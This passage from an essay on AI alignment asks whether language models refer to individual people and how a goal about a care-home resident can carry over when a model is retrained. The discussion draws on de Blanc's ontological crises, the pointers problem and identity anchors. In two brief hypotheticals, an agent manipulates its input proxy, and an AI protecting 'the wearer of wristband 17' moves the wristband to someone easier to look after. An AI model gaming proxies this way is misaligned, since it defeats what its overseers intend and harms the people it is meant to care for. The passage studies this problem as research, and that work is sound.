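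Internalists reply that reference depends on the speaker's mind. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, hold that people, rather than words, refer. Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader exactly the same marks, but the reader suspects an intention only behind Luke's. A model has no such intention and lacks the mental structures that connect language to the world in people. Baggio and Murphy also point out that causal histories can explain reference for only a narrow class of words. It is hard to say what "democracy" would trace back to, or where "here" is for a model.

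Names of people belong to that narrow class, so this last objection does little to weaken the developer's case. Baggio and Murphy also offer the developer a fallback: a model's sentences can be *about* whatever they would be about if a person had written them, even though the model refers to nothing. That would be enough for checking the model's statements about Mrs Okafor, but not for giving it a goal about her, because its link to her would depend on the people who read the output.

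### Marion Starlight

These arguments all concern names that appear in the model's training text. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask what happens when a model generates a new name.

Lederman and Mahowald start from the view that a model is a tool for passing on human knowledge, like a library. A photocopy of a biography refers to Shakespeare because the biography's author did, even if the copier ran by accident. They call this *derivative* reference and argue that it covers most of what models write, including new sentences, provided that training makes the output depend on what is intelligible in the training texts.

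They then asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name and state true facts about the person under that name. The model described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet for the rights of the third estate, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably no training text uses it for him, so the model had no earlier use of the name to copy the reference from.

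Someone else's intentions might fill the gap, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **The people who rated the model's answers in training.** Models without such training also seem to write meaningful text.
- **The model's builders.** *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* looks to the designers' intentions. But one team might build a model to measure how probable sentences are and another might build the same model as a chatbot, and it would be odd if only the second model's words referred.
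- **The person who wrote the prompt.** A random generator could produce the same prompt by chance, and the answer would seem to refer just as well.
- **The reader.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising, but a reader would understand letters that the wind had drawn in sand equally well.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model intends the name to refer to Robespierre. According to interpretationism, one theory of mind, a system has intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. They treat the case as evidence that the model has this intention, not as proof, because many philosophers reject the theory.

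The description is weak evidence of whom the name refers to. The best-known pamphlet for the third estate was by Sieyès, who outlived the Revolution, so the model may have combined two men in the description. Experiments on activations could help. If the activations at "Marion Starlight" led the model to stored facts about Robespierre that the conversation never mentioned, such as his birthplace, the model would have tied the new name to a stored pointer. If the model could only repeat what it had already written, the name would refer at most to whoever fitted the description.

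### The same texts, a new model

Suppose developers train a new model from a new random start on the same texts, including some about Mrs Okafor. Each account implies an answer to whether "Mrs Okafor" still refers to her. The answers in the table are inferences from the accounts, not quotations.

| Account | Does the new model's "Mrs Okafor" refer to the same woman? | What would change the answer |
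|---|---|---|
| Description theory | Only if what the new model associates with the name still fits her best | Different associations from a different random start |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Yes, if the model counts as part of the community | Texts in which the name has another history |
| Koch | Yes, because training again continues the usage in the texts | Training that doesn't continue existing usage |
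| Ostertag | Not on the strength of the texts alone | Finding that models do intend to follow usage, or that Kripke's condition is unnecessary |
| Baggio and Murphy | Neither model refers, though the output of both can be about her | Intentions and mental structures like those of people |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Yes for her real name, but a name that the old model invented for her is lost | Giving the new model the old conversation |

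On the causal accounts, retraining should hardly affect whom a name refers to, since new weights don't alter the name's history. But a model that refers to the right person can still harm her. A retrained model might attach Mr Lindqvist's diet to Mrs Okafor and recommend a meal she is allergic to, and by these accounts it would still be referring to her, as Luke refers to Peano. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes a related complaint, that reference looks too thin if it is only a link from an output back to an object.

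Namesakes are a problem even for the causal accounts. Kripke would say that two women called Anna Weber have different names that happen to be spelled alike. If a model learned from texts about both women and merged them, its "Anna Weber" would have a causal history leading back to each of them. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that the variety of the training data could make a model's reference indeterminate, as happens on a smaller scale with people.

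The accounts are also mostly about words in a model's output, but a goal might depend on an internal vector that the model never turns into a word. Coelho Mollo and Millière address internal states directly in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They argue that a state refers if the system's learning history selected it because it carries information that guides successful behaviour. A retrained model would then have an internal state that refers to Mrs Okafor only if its own training had selected one.

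### Carrying a goal into a new model

A goal needs more than a name with the right history, because the AI has to evaluate situations using its current model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the motion of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms in the old sense. The goal would then no longer determine which states are good, a problem de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

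An agent could avoid the crisis if its goal depended only on its own inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because an input is only a proxy for what the builders want, and the agent may manipulate it. He instead uses a function φ to translate each state of the new model into a state of the old one. If *U* gives each old state a value, then *U*(φ(*s*)) gives a value to each new state *s*.

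To find φ, he uses small models with a fixed number of hidden states. A matrix *T*<sup>x</sup> gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state after action *x*, and a matrix *A* gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. A good map should let either model stand in for the other. To predict what action *x* does in the new model, one should be able to translate the state into the old model, apply the action there and translate back. De Blanc therefore looks for φ and a reverse map, which he writes φ<sup>−1</sup> although it needn't be an exact inverse, that together minimise

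Σ<sub>x</sub> *D*(*T*<sub>1</sub><sup>x</sup> ‖ φ<sup>−1</sup>*T*<sub>0</sub><sup>x</sup>φ) + *D*(*A*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *A*<sub>0</sub>φ) + Σ<sub>x</sub> *D*(*T*<sub>0</sub><sup>x</sup> ‖ φ*T*<sub>1</sub><sup>x</sup>φ<sup>−1</sup>) + *D*(*A*<sub>0</sub> ‖ *A*<sub>1</sub>φ<sup>−1</sup>)

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the columns of the matrices. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in the two terms with *A*, which would give matrices of the wrong size. This version follows the paper's explanation.)

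In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are five places. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step. In the best of ten runs, each end mapped to the same end of the old corridor, the second place to the old second and the fourth to the old third. The middle place, which has no counterpart, mapped to each of the two old inner places with probability about one half. The translated goal gives the right end a value of 1 and every other place 0, as it should.

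De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. It also requires writing both models as matrices, which nobody can do for a language model. It is useful here because it defines exactly what a map could preserve.

### Goals about things nobody observes directly

In the corridor, the agent can see when it has reached its goal, but people can't do this for most of their goals. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures from two possible worlds and asks which is better. One world contains a genocide that the pictures don't show, so the person ranks the worlds about equally, even though they would still prefer the world without the genocide.

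What people want depends on *latent variables*, the parts of their model of the world that they infer rather than observe. Yet they want the things themselves to be a certain way, not just their estimates of them. The developer wants Mrs Okafor to be free of pain, and the developer's model represents both her and her pain only as latent variables. *The pointers problem distilled* warns that an AI trained only on people's judgements would learn to satisfy their estimates, so it would count suffering nobody could see as no suffering. The AI needs a variable in its own model that corresponds to the developer's, and it may not have one.

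*Natural Latents* (2025) works out which latent variables are guaranteed to have a translation. In the exact case with two observations *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, such a variable Λ must meet two conditions: either observation alone must determine Λ, so Λ = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) = *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>), and the two observations must be independent once Λ is known. Suppose a nurse's note and a pharmacy bill both give the resident's number, and everything else in them is unrelated. The number then meets both conditions. If the bill instead gives only a surname that two residents share, the first condition fails. Exact cases are rare in practice, and the paper mostly works with approximate ones.

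### Two sisters whom the model can't tell apart

De Blanc requires that the map depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. This is reasonable, since a label such as "state 7" means nothing in another model. But it has the awkward consequence that the map can't distinguish between people who play the same part in a model.

Suppose the old model represents two elderly sisters, Ada and Bea, as persons A and B. It contains the facts that each is the other's sister, lives on the first floor and takes sugar in her tea. The goal protects only A, because only Ada is on the developer's list. The new model represents persons Y and Z with the same facts, and also contains the fact that Y takes heart pills.

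One map matches Y to A and Z to B, and another matches Y to B and Z to A. Both preserve everything in the old model, but the goal protects Y under the first map and Z under the second. We can't use the heart pills to choose between the maps, because the old model has nothing to compare them with. Marking A as "the one the goal protects" doesn't help either, since nobody in the new model has that mark yet.

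This is true in general. Swapping the sisters rearranges the old model's states, so that the state in which Ada is ill changes places with the one in which Bea is ill. Let π be this rearrangement. If it leaves the model unchanged, then

π*T*<sub>0</sub><sup>x</sup>π<sup>−1</sup> = *T*<sub>0</sub><sup>x</sup> for every action *x*, and *A*<sub>0</sub>π = *A*<sub>0</sub>

Replacing any map φ with πφ, and φ<sup>−1</sup> with φ<sup>−1</sup>π<sup>−1</sup>, doesn't change the score from de Blanc's formula. The first term then compares *T*<sub>1</sub><sup>x</sup> with φ<sup>−1</sup>π<sup>−1</sup>*T*<sub>0</sub><sup>x</sup>πφ, which equals φ<sup>−1</sup>*T*<sub>0</sub><sup>x</sup>φ, the same as before, and the other terms don't change either. No amount of computing will therefore show which map is right, and the same holds for any other score that uses only structure. A program can choose at random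 or divide its care equally between the sisters.

The corridor example avoids this problem because de Blanc assumes that both models have the same actions and observations, and the agent sees something different at each end. If the agent could see only whether it was at an end, and could only step forward or turn around, reflecting the corridor would leave the model unchanged. A map that swapped the two ends would then score as well as the correct one.

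For a language model, typed names serve as those fixed observations. If both models receive the names "Ada" and "Bea", and each connects them to the right sisters, swapping the sisters does change the model. The argument applies in full only to people the input doesn't distinguish, such as two Carols with no surname or date of birth. Exact symmetry must be rare in a large model, but near-symmetry is a more realistic worry because a small error can then favour the wrong map, as it can when two people's vectors are close together.

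### Anchors outside the models

An *anchor* breaks the tie. It is something outside both models that connects them to the same person, and it has to be linked to the old model as well as the new one. If nobody recorded which sister was A before the old model disappeared, a photograph taken afterwards shows which woman is Ada but not which sister was A.

Records are the easiest way to fix which person a representation refers to. A resident number that appears in both models' texts distinguishes the sisters immediately, and it also works for people the AI never encounters. But somebody has to keep the records correct and secure, and the residents have to accept that the AI holds personal data about them. If a clerk swaps two files, every later model repeats the mistake, much as later speakers repeated Marco Polo's.

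Continuous observation doesn't depend on any description being true. A camera that follows Ada while one model replaces another can identify her to the new model, even if both models are wrong about her age, her room and her health. Pylyshyn thought the visual system tracks a moving object in this way, as if keeping a finger on it. This method requires constant surveillance, because a single gap can lead the camera to follow the wrong person, for instance if the sisters leave the room together and come back in each other's coats.

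Contact lets the person correct the mistake herself, since a carer can ask Ada who she is and tell the AI. Regular contact also gives a name the repeated connections to its bearer that Devitt describes, so one error needn't last. But contact takes staff time, and it fails when a resident has dementia, lies or has moved away. It can also make an error permanent, because if the carers greet Bea as Ada for a year, each greeting strengthens the name's connection to the wrong sister.

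An anchor can also replace the person in an AI's goal. An AI whose goal is to protect the wearer of wristband 17 will protect whoever wears it, and it could meet the goal by moving the wristband to someone easier to look after. This is another case of the pointers problem. The AI should treat the wristband as evidence of where Ada is, and be ready to reject that evidence if her face, records and answers conflict with it.

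### Systems that never meet anyone

All this makes a language model's failure to keep track of Mrs Okafor weak evidence that an AI that saw and talked to her every day would fail too. The models in the experiments mostly predict text. They have no continuing contact with her or anyone else, so nothing in their training rewards keeping track of one individual through changes in her description. An AI with daily contact might develop quite different pointers.

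But language models are learned systems that fail in ways contact alone wouldn't prevent, and researchers can inspect their pointers, copy them from one run to another and switch them off. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A language model that sends commands to a robot doesn't gain any new ability to refer just because the robot moves. Reference depends on whether training selected internal states for tracking the right things. A robot in the care home would have much better anchors than a text predictor, but it would still have to connect the woman in front of it to whichever internal state carries the goal. If it made that connection through order of mention, or through a name that two residents share, it could look at Mrs Okafor and act on what it had learned about someone else.
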